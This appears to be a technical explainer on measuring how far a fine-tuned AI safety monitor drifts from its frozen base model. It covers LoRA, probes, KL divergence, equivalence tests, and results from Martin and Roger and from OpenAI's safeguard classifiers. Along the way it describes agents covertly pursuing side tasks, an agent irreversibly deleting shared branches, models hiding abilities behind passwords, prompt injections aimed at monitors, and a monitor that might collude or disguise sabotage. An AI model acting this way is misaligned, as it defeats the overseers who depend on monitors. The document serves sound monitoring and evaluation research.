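# Measuring and limiting how far an adapted monitor drifts from its frozen base model

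## What is an adapted monitor, and why does its distance from the base model matter?

A monitor is a language model that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system and scores how suspicious or harmful they are. AI companies use monitors to catch people who want help with something dangerous, such as making a chemical weapon, and to catch AI agents (models that run commands and edit files on a user's behalf) when they do something nobody asked for. Many monitors are general-purpose models that follow a written instruction without special training. Training on labelled examples can make them more accurate and more robust. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studies such training. The base model is the model that a developer starts from, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) frozen at the values they had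 when the developer examined it. The adapted monitor is the model that the training produces.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident that shows what a monitor has to judge. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's monitor should block a command like this one. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and its first stage outputs a single word, "yes" to block or "no" to allow.

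Other monitors return a number. Martin and Roger's monitor reasons in writing, then gives a score from 0 to 100. A score below 25 means clean, 50 to 75 means suspicious, and above 75 means clear evidence of sabotage, side tasks or subverted oversight. The branch deletion might get a 65. To get a score faster, they have the model answer with a single token (the unit of text a language model produces at each step), either 1 or 0. The score is then the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "0" returns 0.75.

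A developer may trust a small model as a monitor because tests showed it was too weak to work against its developers. This reasoning is called an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates it with a diamond that is safe even when nobody locks it up, because the robber is an infant. For an AI system, the argument depends on several claims. Testers list the ways the system could cause unacceptable harm and design safe stand-in tasks that it would have to manage before it could do any of them. The system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) on good demonstrations, and there is reason to think that fine-tuning would have brought the ability out. The system also continues to fail the tasks as developers modify it. An adapted monitor has been modified by training, so tests on the base model don't establish that last claim.

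How much this distance matters depends on how weak the base model was. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the level that the testers consider dangerous. A model that fails even the easy versions of a task can improve a good deal and still be harmless, unlike one that only just fails the real task. The developer could repeat all the tests after each round of training. Measuring or limiting the distance from the base model is meant to reduce the testing needed, or to reveal something that repeating the tests would miss.

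### Where training can act

There are four places where a developer can put the training, and they differ in how much of the base model they touch.

The lightest adapted monitor is a probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe multiplies each number by a trained weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The layers whose activations it uses are called the trunk. A probe is the simplest output-only head, a trained component that turns the trunk's activations into a score and sends nothing back into generation, so the base model's text stays the same. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. One averages the activations over the whole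 prompt, which works badly when the prompt is long and the harmful passage is short. Another scores every token, smooths the scores with a moving average and takes the highest smoothed value.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained a separate branch that leaves the main model at some layer and has its own version of the layers above that point. The branch completes a question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not", while the original last layers go on producing ordinary text. With a single retrained layer, this classifier did about as well as a separate model that takes roughly a quarter as much compute to run as the main one, and retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. They attached the branch to the large model being guarded, whereas a developer who wants to rely on an earlier examination would attach it in the same way to the small model that was examined. They did not test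 any of this against people attacking the classifiers directly, so the comparison is weak evidence about robustness.

A LoRA adapter goes inside the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave a weight matrix W frozen and to add to it the product of two much smaller trained matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. (Hu and colleagues write the product as BA, with the letters swapped.) The rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in which it acts, is at most r. AB reduces any input vector to r numbers and can move the layer's output only within a space of r dimensions. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the base model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has 262,144 trained numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in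 the matrix itself. Martin and Roger used rank 32 on every attention and feed-forward projection of their models. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for some tasks on GPT-3, where the matrices have rank up to 12,288.

An adapter changes the activations that later layers receive, so unlike a probe, it can affect the text the model produces. A developer who has kept the adapter's matrices A and B can subtract their product from the weights to recover the base model.

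Training all weights removes even the limit on rank. But Hu and colleagues point out that adapters come close to the expressive power of full training when they are applied to every matrix and their rank r is raised to the full rank of those matrices.

### Three meanings of drift

Drift is any difference between the adapted monitor and the base model. It can be a difference in weights, output probabilities or capabilities, and one of these can change a lot while the others change little.

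A model's weights can change a lot without changing its outputs. In the attention layers of a language model, one matrix often feeds into another with only a weighted average between them. If we multiply every number in the first matrix by ten and divide every number in the second by ten, the two changes cancel, and the model gives the same probabilities for every text, apart from rounding error.

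The size of a change in a model's output probabilities doesn't always match the size of the change in its capabilities. Suppose the right answer to a question is "7", and the base model gives "7" a probability of 0.49 and "8" a probability of 0.51. Training then swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is only 0.0008 nats. Yet on a test made up of such questions that counts only the most likely answer, the model's score rises from zero to 100%. Now suppose instead that the base model writes "7" with probability 0.99 and "seven" with probability 0.01, and training swaps these. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats, more than five thousand times as large, but the model's ability to do arithmetic hasn't changed.

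Experimental evidence also suggests that changing very few weights can have a large effect on capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the targeted performance gap. Those figures are the number of weights altered, not how far each one moved, so the result does not show that a change of small size has the same effect. It does show that we can't assume a model keeps most of its old limits just because nearly all its weights are unchanged.

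### Gains, losses and abilities that were already there

A capability gain is a task that the adapted monitor does better than the base model, and a capability loss is one that it does worse. If the monitor is trusted because it is too weak to be dangerous, that trust depends on it having no dangerous gains. Becoming worse at chemistry, for example, doesn't weaken the case that it is harmless. But its usefulness depends on it having no serious losses, since a monitor that has lost some of its ability to read computer code will overlook things in code. Losses on earlier tasks caused by training on a new one are called forgetting. An average over many tests can hide both gains and losses, because a gain in one subject cancels a loss in another.

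A developer may trust a model because it behaved well under examination, even though it is capable of causing harm. *Safety Cases* illustrates this with a robber who could steal the diamond but does not. Such a developer has to worry about changes in what the model tends to do, which can happen without any change in what it can do. For that purpose, drift in output probabilities is a better measure than drift in test scores.

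Some gains are new abilities, and others come from elicitation, which means using prompting, repeated sampling or light training to draw out an ability the model already has. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. The word "practically" matters because a language model gives nearly every string some probability above zero, so in a strict sense it can already write anything. Training counts as elicitation if it makes reachable behaviour more frequent, and as creation if it brings new behaviour within reach. In the example above, the base model would have answered "7" on about half of all attempts if allowed to sample, so the jump in its test score was pure elicitation.

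Li and Liu's account also explains why an elicited gain can be so abrupt. Suppose training rewards good answers and penalises KL divergence from the base model with strength β. The optimal distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and rescales. A rare answer overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of their original probabilities. If β is 0.1 and the common answer was originally 99 times as likely, that threshold is about 0.46. A tiny increase in the advantage across this threshold makes a behaviour that formerly appeared once in a hundred attempts the most likely one. Li and Liu acknowledge that their account is more a way of thinking than a method of measurement, because the limit of what the model can reach depends on the sampling method, the test and the computing budget.

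Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that a developer can compute. A model may fail a test in the same way whether an ability is latent or absent, but the two cases should differ in how much the model has to learn. So they take the model's loss on each training example before it has trained on that example, subtract the final model's average loss on test data, and add up the differences. For example, two models might both begin by guessing on yes-or-no verdicts, a loss of 0.69 nats, and both end at 0.10. If one gets there after ten examples, its sum is about 6 nats; if the other improves steadily over a thousand, its sum is about 295. The low sum suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had, and the high sum suggests that training taught it a new one. Experiments in *Bits That Count*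 are consistent with this. Where an ability was there to be elicited, a few bits of information in a single example often unlocked a large part of the model's best performance. The method is of limited use for a monitor because it only classifies improvement on the training task, which is giving verdicts, and the worry is mostly about other tasks.

That worry has some basis. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often fully restored a hidden ability without the password, and training on one ability could also restore others, including some locked with a different password. Because the researchers hid these abilities by fine-tuning, an ability that is dormant for natural reasons may behave differently. Martin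 and Roger, who did not lock their models, found that training on one-token verdicts also improved the models' written reasoning and summaries.

For a developer who relies on the monitor being weak, an elicited gain is no safer than a new one, because the risk depends on what the monitor can now do. An elicited gain also means that the base model already had the ability and the original examination missed it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes numerous cases in which people drew latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A comparison with the base model is therefore only as reliable as the original examination of that model.

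### Guarantees and evidence

Developers can check or limit drift in several ways, some of which support much stronger conclusions than others. A guarantee is a conclusion that follows from stated, checkable assumptions, either for every input or with a stated probability for a stated distribution of inputs. For example, an adapter can be guaranteed to change a certain matrix by at most rank 32, which anyone can confirm from the shapes of A and B. Evidence is a measurement that makes a conclusion more likely without ruling out its opposite. For example, the adapted monitor's failure on the same hacking tasks that the base model failed is evidence that it cannot hack.

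There are four kinds of checks. Capability tests compare what the base model and the monitor can do on chosen tasks. KL divergence measures how much their output probabilities differ on text held out of training. Other checks limit the rank or size of the change to the model's weight matrices. Output-only heads leave all the base model's weights unchanged and confine training to a component that produces only a score.

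## Does training a monitor to give verdicts change what else it can do?

Training an adapter to give one-word verdicts can also change how the model reasons and summarises. The best evidence comes from Martin and Roger, who trained models on a single token per example and then tested them on tasks that required whole paragraphs. Their results show that drift spreads beyond the trained task. But because they aimed to build better monitors, most of their tests concern monitoring and provide little evidence about whether drift reaches dangerous abilities.

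### Training on a single token

Martin and Roger used Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each model has an instruct mode, in which it answers immediately, and a thinking mode, in which it reasons in writing first. They trained the rank-32 adapters in instruct mode. The model read a question and a transcript, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) depended only on the verdict token:

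loss = −log p(correct verdict | question, transcript)

A model that gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, for example, has a loss of 0.11 nats.

Training makes "1" more likely at the end of a harmful transcript by changing how the layers process the whole transcript. The same adapters are still active when the model later writes a summary, and the loss doesn't penalise changes to that summary. Using low-rank adapters doesn't prevent these changes, since training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly even at rank one.

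Two of the five datasets consist of about 50,000 synthetic conversations each. In one, the model judges whether the user wants help with chemical harm, and in the other, with cyber harm such as breaking into accounts. ControlArena has 4,000 transcripts of AI agents, some of which carry out a side task nobody requested. Martin and Roger trained on two of its four settings and kept the other two for testing. Covert Reasoning has 1,500 pieces of written reasoning about biology questions, in some of which the model also secretly works on a mathematics problem. The last dataset, 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, is deliberately unrelated to monitoring.

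Martin and Roger report most results as AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On the two ControlArena settings kept for testing, a monitor trained only on cyber harm gained 75% as much as one trained on other ControlArena agent transcripts. For example, if training on agent transcripts raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.90, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.85. When Martin and Roger combined the two kinds of data, adding cyber data still helped even when there was 14 times as much of it as agent data. Training on cyber data with prompt injections (text meant to trick the monitor into a favourable verdict) in the users' messages also made the monitor better at resisting injections in an agent's messages, although this depended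 on the learning rate.

### Effects on reasoning and summaries

Those results are all for one-token verdicts. Martin and Roger also tested the 8B model in thinking mode, where it reasons before answering, though they had never trained it in that mode. After training on one-token cyber-harm verdicts, its AUC in thinking mode rose from 0.84 to 0.94, which means it ranked about 6 in 100 pairs of transcripts the wrong way round, down from about 16. A monitor that only became more suspicious of everything wouldn't improve like this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

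Part of the improvement came from detecting the side task more often. When Martin and Roger had each model reason about a transcript eight times, the untrained model mentioned the side task in some attempts, while the trained model mentioned it in nearly all of them. The trained model was also more likely to give a high score once it had detected the side task. The more consistent detection looks like elicitation under Li and Liu's definition, since the untrained model could already find the side task in some attempts.

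In another of their experiments, the model labelled transcripts in thinking mode, trained on its own labels as one-token verdicts, and repeated this five times. Without seeing any true labels, it approached the performance of a model trained on them. Its own labels contained only what it could already work out, so this improvement must also have come largely from abilities it had before.

Training also changed how models summarised transcripts. A model trained on agent transcripts mentioned the dangerous action more often in its summaries, and more often described it as suspicious. A model trained on cyber harm mentioned the action no more often than before, but called it suspicious more often when it did. The second model's judgement had changed, but there was no sign that it had become better at detecting the action. A developer who wants to know whether a monitor has become more capable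 needs to separate changes in detection from changes in judgement, because either would look like an improvement if the developer only counted the summaries that raise an alarm.

Martin and Roger compared one-token training with reinforcement learning, which trains the reasoning itself. The model wrote eight answers to each transcript, and each answer earned a reward if its final score from 0 to 100 fell on the correct side of 50. One-token training improved the reasoning monitor about as much as reinforcement learning did, and one-token training followed by reinforcement learning produced the strongest monitor. Martin and Roger did not tune the reinforcement learning carefully and do not claim that one-token training can replace it. Even so, a developer can't assume that training on a single token will leave a model's reasoning unchanged.

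The size of the effect may be specific to Qwen3. In preliminary tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that always reasons before it answers, the gains in reasoned verdicts were small and inconsistent.

### Overflowing and sticking

Training on a single question also made the models worse in two ways, which Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking. In overflowing, a model trained to answer whether a conversation was about a cyber attack also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation. In sticking, a model trained on cyber harm was asked "is the user French?" about similar conversations. It kept answering "yes" for the harmful ones, though it would have answered correctly before training.

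Both failures arise because the question never changes during training. A model that checks for harm regardless of the question gets the same loss as one that uses the question, so training does not favor the second. Accuracy on the monitor's original task does not reveal either failure. Sticking is a particular problem for developers who revise a monitor's policy, because the monitor may keep enforcing the old one.

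Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems and made the monitor only slightly worse at its original task. Martin and Roger got better results by training on all the verdicts first and the instructions afterwards than by mixing the two, because the verdicts had little influence in mixed batches. An ordinary answer averaged 4,000 tokens and a verdict has one, so in a batch of 63 answers and one verdict, the verdict would supply one token in about 252,000. With 3,000 verdicts followed by 200,000 instruction examples, most of the benefit remained, particularly in the largest model.

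For the second stage of training, Martin and Roger discarded the answers in their instruction dataset and had the original Qwen3 model write new ones. Training on text sampled from the base model reduces the forward KL divergence, KL(base || adapted), on those prompts, because the loss equals that divergence plus a constant. So this stage trains the monitor to follow instructions and also pulls its outputs back towards the base model's, though not on prompts unlike those in the dataset.

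Instruction training can also damage a monitor. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three released safety classifiers on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples. One of them, IBM's Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none. This is weak evidence, since they tested only 20 prompts and identified refusals by keyword, and a classifier's job is to label a harmful prompt rather than refuse it. They also trained on the dataset's existing answers, which may help explain why their result differs from Martin and Roger's.

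### What happened to general abilities

Martin and Roger ran two tests unrelated to monitoring. After training on 42,000 cyber-harm examples, the 8B model went from 0.854 to 0.856 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and from 0.595 to 0.596 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects.

These scores suggest there were no large, general losses, but they don't rule out narrower ones. The same kind of training caused sticking, which is a failure to follow instructions. IFEval tests instruction following but didn't detect this failure, presumably because its prompts look nothing like conversations about hacking. A developer who tests only on text unlike the training data may therefore miss the changes that matter most to the monitor's work.

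Other classifiers have lost more. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a family of small safety classifiers, one of which, Omni, is meant to remain useful for other tasks. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones, Omni scored 0.74, while the GLiNER2 model it was made from scored 0.86. On Banking77, which tests sorting bank customers' questions, Omni scored 0.59, down from 0.70. GLiNER2 doesn't generate text, so these results are weak evidence of how much a language model would lose, but they are a reason to check each monitor rather than rely on the result for Qwen3.

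For a monitor that a developer trusts because it is weak, other abilities matter, including writing working attacks, inserting a bug that reviewers won't notice, and coordinating with the AI system under observation. Martin and Roger tested none of these. Their monitor became better at recognising sabotage. The same understanding might help a model disguise its own sabotage, or the improvement might be confined to reading transcripts. The unchanged MMLU-Pro score doesn't show which is true, because a model can become better at a long practical task without becoming better at exam questions.

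### What OpenAI tested and what it assumed

The published evaluations of released safety classifiers also leave these abilities largely untested. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, trained its generative Qwen3Guard classifiers from general Qwen3 models on 1.19 million labelled examples and evaluated them on moderation tasks, such as identifying harmful prompts and recognising refusals. Qwen also reports scores in mathematics, coding and science, but for a chat model that it trained with the classifier's verdicts as a reward.

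OpenAI compared its classifiers with their base models on a wider range of tests. It trained gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Each classifier reads a policy, reasons about a piece of content and labels it. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, from *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

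| Test | 120b before | 120b after | 20b before | 20b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content labelled correctly under every policy at once | 32.5 | 46.3 | 32.1 | 43.6 |
| Exam questions in 14 languages, low reasoning effort | 74.1 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| Exam questions in 14 languages, high reasoning effort | 81.3 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system message | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
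| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 16.8 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 7.2 |

OpenAI describes the exam results as parity at all levels of reasoning effort, which is fair at high effort. At low effort, the averages rose by 4.0 and 5.2 points, and the smaller model's score in Swahili rose from 46.2 to 55.5. The new low-effort averages are still below the base models' averages at high effort, so the training may have made existing knowledge easier to use without adding any. The gains could come from the trained models reasoning for longer at low effort, but OpenAI gives no figures for reasoning length.

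The classifiers tended to do worse when a user's message conflicted with higher-ranking instructions, even though OpenAI had trained them on such conflicts. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why. It doesn't recommend these models for chat, and ran most of the tests because people could use them that way anyway. The comparison still shows that training a model to apply policies can improve it in some ways and worsen it in others.

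OpenAI did not repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities on the classifiers. It reasoned that its earlier study of worst-case risks from gpt-oss also applied to them, because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, gave it a web browser and trained it on biology questions and faulty laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the rest. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles. Its score on harder puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it failed every exercise in a simulated network unless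 it had hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either area. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI's argument is quite strong for the risks it covers. If determined training in biology couldn't bring the model to the threshold, training it to label content is unlikely to do so by accident. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so an attacker might get further. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from High capability and unlikely to reach it with a little more training. They also didn't test for hidden sabotage or collusion, and a model well below High can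 still be capable enough to undermine the people who rely on it as a monitor.

The argument also depends on what is in the training data. Martin and Roger trained their cyber-harm monitor on tens of thousands of conversations about computer security, and in the harmful ones the assistant gives the user detailed help. The loss never rewarded the model for writing such help, but training still updated the adapters on conversations that contained it. The developer of such a monitor can't claim to have added no cybersecurity data, and would need to test the monitor's hacking ability again.

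## What can capability tests before and after training show?

To find out whether training has made a monitor better at hacking, a developer can give the same hacking tasks to the monitor and to the base model and compare the results. With enough tasks, the comparison can show that the average change is smaller than a stated amount, but not that nothing changed. It covers only the abilities, settings and kinds of input tested.

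### Comparing the models item by item

Both models should get the same items, with the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring, because small differences in procedure can outweigh the effect of training. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) rescored one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the rule for finding the final answer in the text, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so running both models on the same machine is safest.

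The developer then marks every answer right or wrong. An item counts as +1 if only the monitor gets it right, −1 if only the base model does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers, Δ, is the change in accuracy. Its standard error, which measures how much Δ would vary from one random sample of items to another, is

SE = √((c − Δ²) / n)

where n is the number of items and c is the share of them on which exactly one model was right. An item that both models find too hard adds nothing to c, so differences in difficulty between items mostly drop out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison over comparing the two models' overall scores.

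The formula assumes that the items are independent. Kaplan asked the models each question in six wordings, and a model that answers one wording badly will probably answer the others badly too. He therefore treated his 180 prompts as 30 independent questions.

If the models sample their answers, the randomness adds further noise, which the developer can reduce by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. On a test of 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the standard error of a paired comparison is 4 points with one answer per question and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

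### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer tests both models on 1,000 programming problems. The base model solves 60 that the monitor fails, and the monitor solves 50 that the base model fails. The monitor's score is 1.0 percentage point lower, and 11% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The standard error of the difference is √((0.11 − 0.0001) / 1,000), or about 1.05 points. If the developer treated the scores as two independent samples, it would be about 2.05 points at an accuracy of 70%. *evalci* (2026) notes that even on a few thousand items, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise.

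If the true difference were zero, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time (p = 0.34), so an ordinary significance test would not count this result as surprising. The developer might then report "no significant difference" and conclude that the monitor's capability has not changed.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that there were too few data to detect one. A developer could get a non-significant result on purpose by using fewer items. With 100 items and the same proportions, the 90% confidence interval would run from −6.5 to +4.5 points, so the difference would be "not significant" even though the monitor could have gained 4 points.

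An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data contradict it. The developer first declares an equivalence margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. Here the margin is 2 points. Tomek and colleagues recommend two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error:

- Assume that the monitor has really gained at least 2 points. The observed change of −1.0 is 2.9 standard errors below that, which would be very unlikely (p = 0.002), so the developer can reject the assumption.
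- Assume that the monitor has really lost at least 2 points. The observed change is only 0.95 standard errors above that (p = 0.17), so the developer can't reject it.

The 90% interval leads to the same decision. It extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of −1.0, from about −2.7 to +0.7. The upper end is below +2, but the lower end is beyond −2. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% risk at its own end.

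The data therefore support "no gain above 2 points" but not "no loss above 2 points". If developers trust the monitor because it is weak, that may be all they need from this test. To show that it is still as useful at programming, they need more items. The number needed for an 80% chance of passing both tests, if the true difference is zero, is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × c / m²

where m is the margin. With c at 0.11 and m at 0.02, n is about 2,360. With only 1,000 items, even a monitor exactly as accurate as its base model would pass both tests only about one time in five.

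Singh's formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.282, which gives about 1,700 items. With that many, each one-sided test passes 80% of the time, but both pass only about 60% of the time. The smaller sample is right for a developer who only needs to rule out a gain.

Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number of items needed, to about 9,400. The test also needs more items if the true difference isn't zero, because it then has to distinguish that difference from the margin.

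Most published comparisons are too small to show whether two models perform equally well. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it, each on one task. In 1,207 of them, the data showed neither that the two models were equivalent within 2 points nor that they differed significantly. He also examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had a margin set in advance for how much worse the compressed model could score.

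### Choosing the margin

The right margin for gains depends on how close the base model is to a dangerous level. If testers regard a score of 30% on a hacking test as dangerous, a gain of 5 points is tolerable when the base model scores 10% but not when it scores 27%. The margin for losses can differ because it depends on how many missed attacks the developer can accept.

The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they will tend to widen it until the monitor passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its comparisons would have passed, and calls these figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are unimportant. The corresponding figure in the example, 2.7 points, is worth reporting, but the developer would still have to explain why a change of that size doesn't matter.

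The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, includes a similar comparison. Developers can skip some of the risk assessment for a new model if it counts as "similarly safe" to a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities. The code doesn't specify how many points count as negligible, but developers must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error. They must also have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

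### Answers that change while the score stays the same

In the example, the score moved by 1 point while 11% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called such changes flips. They studied models compressed by quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. Across seven benchmarks, six quantization methods changed accuracy by no more than 2 points but flipped up to 13.6% of the answers.

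Gains and losses nearly cancel because, as Dutta and colleagues explain, the model was less sure of its wrong answers to begin with, so they change more often. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes may still be wrong. When Llama2-70b was right, its first choice led its second by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. On 1,000 questions of which the model originally got 600 right, that would turn 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong ones. If between a third and a half of those 53 became right, the score would fall by only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

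The pattern holds across Singh's much larger collection, where the median share of flipped answers was 12% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in half of these, more than 7% of the answers flipped. The share of flipped answers also determines how many items an equivalence test needs. With a 2-point margin, Singh's formula gives 749 items for GPQA, a very hard science test, and 2,164 for the easier MMLU, because compression flips more of MMLU's answers.

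These figures come from compression, which disturbs a model somewhat like random noise. Training changes the model in a particular direction, so gains and losses are less likely to balance. A developer should therefore measure the flips on the actual monitor.

Some answers would flip without any training. Kaplan cites a study of two commercial models in which the same version answered 2.8% and 7.0% of questions differently when asked again. A developer can measure this background rate by running the base model twice. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a stricter practice, due to Blagojevich and Sunderland, of counting only the flips beyond the number caused by restarting the software, changing it, or batching the prompts differently.

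Flips matter for a monitor because they may be concentrated in one ability. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 programming problems are about finding security flaws. The monitor newly solves 30 of these and newly fails 5, while on the other 900 it newly solves 20 and newly fails 55. The totals are still 50 and 60, and the overall score falls by 1.0 point, but the monitor's score on the security problems rises by 25 points.

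If the developer looks for such groups only after seeing the results, some will by chance appear to have changed. It is better to name the important abilities beforehand and give each its own margin. This requires a larger test, because at the same rate of flips each ability needs about as many items as the whole test did.

### Testing the abilities that matter

A model's score on a general benchmark can stay almost the same while its other abilities change. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model on logic, mathematics and multi-step questions. They trained each adapter to make the model match a frozen copy of itself that was given a hint. They then compared every adapter with the base model on the same 25,606 items from five other benchmarks. The score on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects,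 never changed by more than 0.21 points, but scores fell by up to 8.3 points on following instructions and up to 6.1 on short programming tasks.

Each adapter was trained only once, so the confidence intervals don't show how much the results would differ with another random seed. A developer who will deploy one monitor can test just that one, but anyone claiming that a training method is safe has to test several monitors made with it.

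If developers trust a monitor because it is weak, they should also test it for the dangerous abilities that Martin and Roger did not test, such as writing working attacks. To choose these tasks, developers have to judge how the monitor could do damage, and statistical methods don't help with that judgement.

Tasks that are too hard create a different problem. If the monitor and its base model both fail all 1,000 items, the measured difference and its standard error are both zero, which looks like perfect equivalence even though the monitor may have gone from hopeless to nearly succeeding. Medical trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one have the same problem. *Through the looking glass* warns that such a trial may appear to succeed if it can't distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. Developers can add easier versions of each task and score partial progress.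 They can also test a model known to be better, such as a larger one from the same family, and check that it scores higher. If it doesn't, the monitor's unchanged score is weak evidence that its capabilities stayed the same.

Test settings also affect the result. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. He then asked the model about its own conduct, such as whether it would take more access or resources than a task required. With three quarters of the training answers harmful and reasoning switched on, the model declined these opportunities 1.2 points less often than a model trained only on correct answers, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same model declined them 30 points less often.

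Kaplan measured the model's tendencies, and its abilities may not depend on reasoning in the same way. Still, developers often run monitors without reasoning to save time and money, and Martin and Roger found that training on one-token verdicts also changed how a model performed when it reasoned. The monitor and the base model should therefore both be tested with and without reasoning.

### Giving both models the same effort

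Giving the base model and the adapted monitor identical prompts compares their behaviour fairly, but it can give a misleading picture of their abilities. A monitor trained on thousands of one-token verdicts might answer a chemistry question with "1". The test would record a loss of chemistry knowledge, even though a few words of instruction or a little further training might bring the right answer back. This error is dangerous for a monitor that has to be weak, because it can hide a gain in ability.

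A developer therefore also needs to compare the two models with the same amount of elicitation. For example, they might try 20 prompts on each model, allow 100 attempts at each task, and fine-tune a copy of each on the same 50 good solutions. If only the monitor got this treatment and the base model kept its old score from a single prompt, gains from the extra elicitation could be mistaken for an effect of training.

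If the monitor does better than the base model on single attempts, but the base model catches up after light training, then training the monitor mostly made easier to reach an ability that the base model already had and the original test missed. If the base model stays behind, the monitor has probably learned something new, although a better prompt for the base model might still have closed the gap.

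The EU code requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and lists fine-tuning, prompting, tools and extra computing time as methods. In practice, models can be given only a few attempts at each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions pass@5 results that developers have published, which measure the share of tasks a model solves at least once in five attempts.

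If a model solves a task with probability q on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

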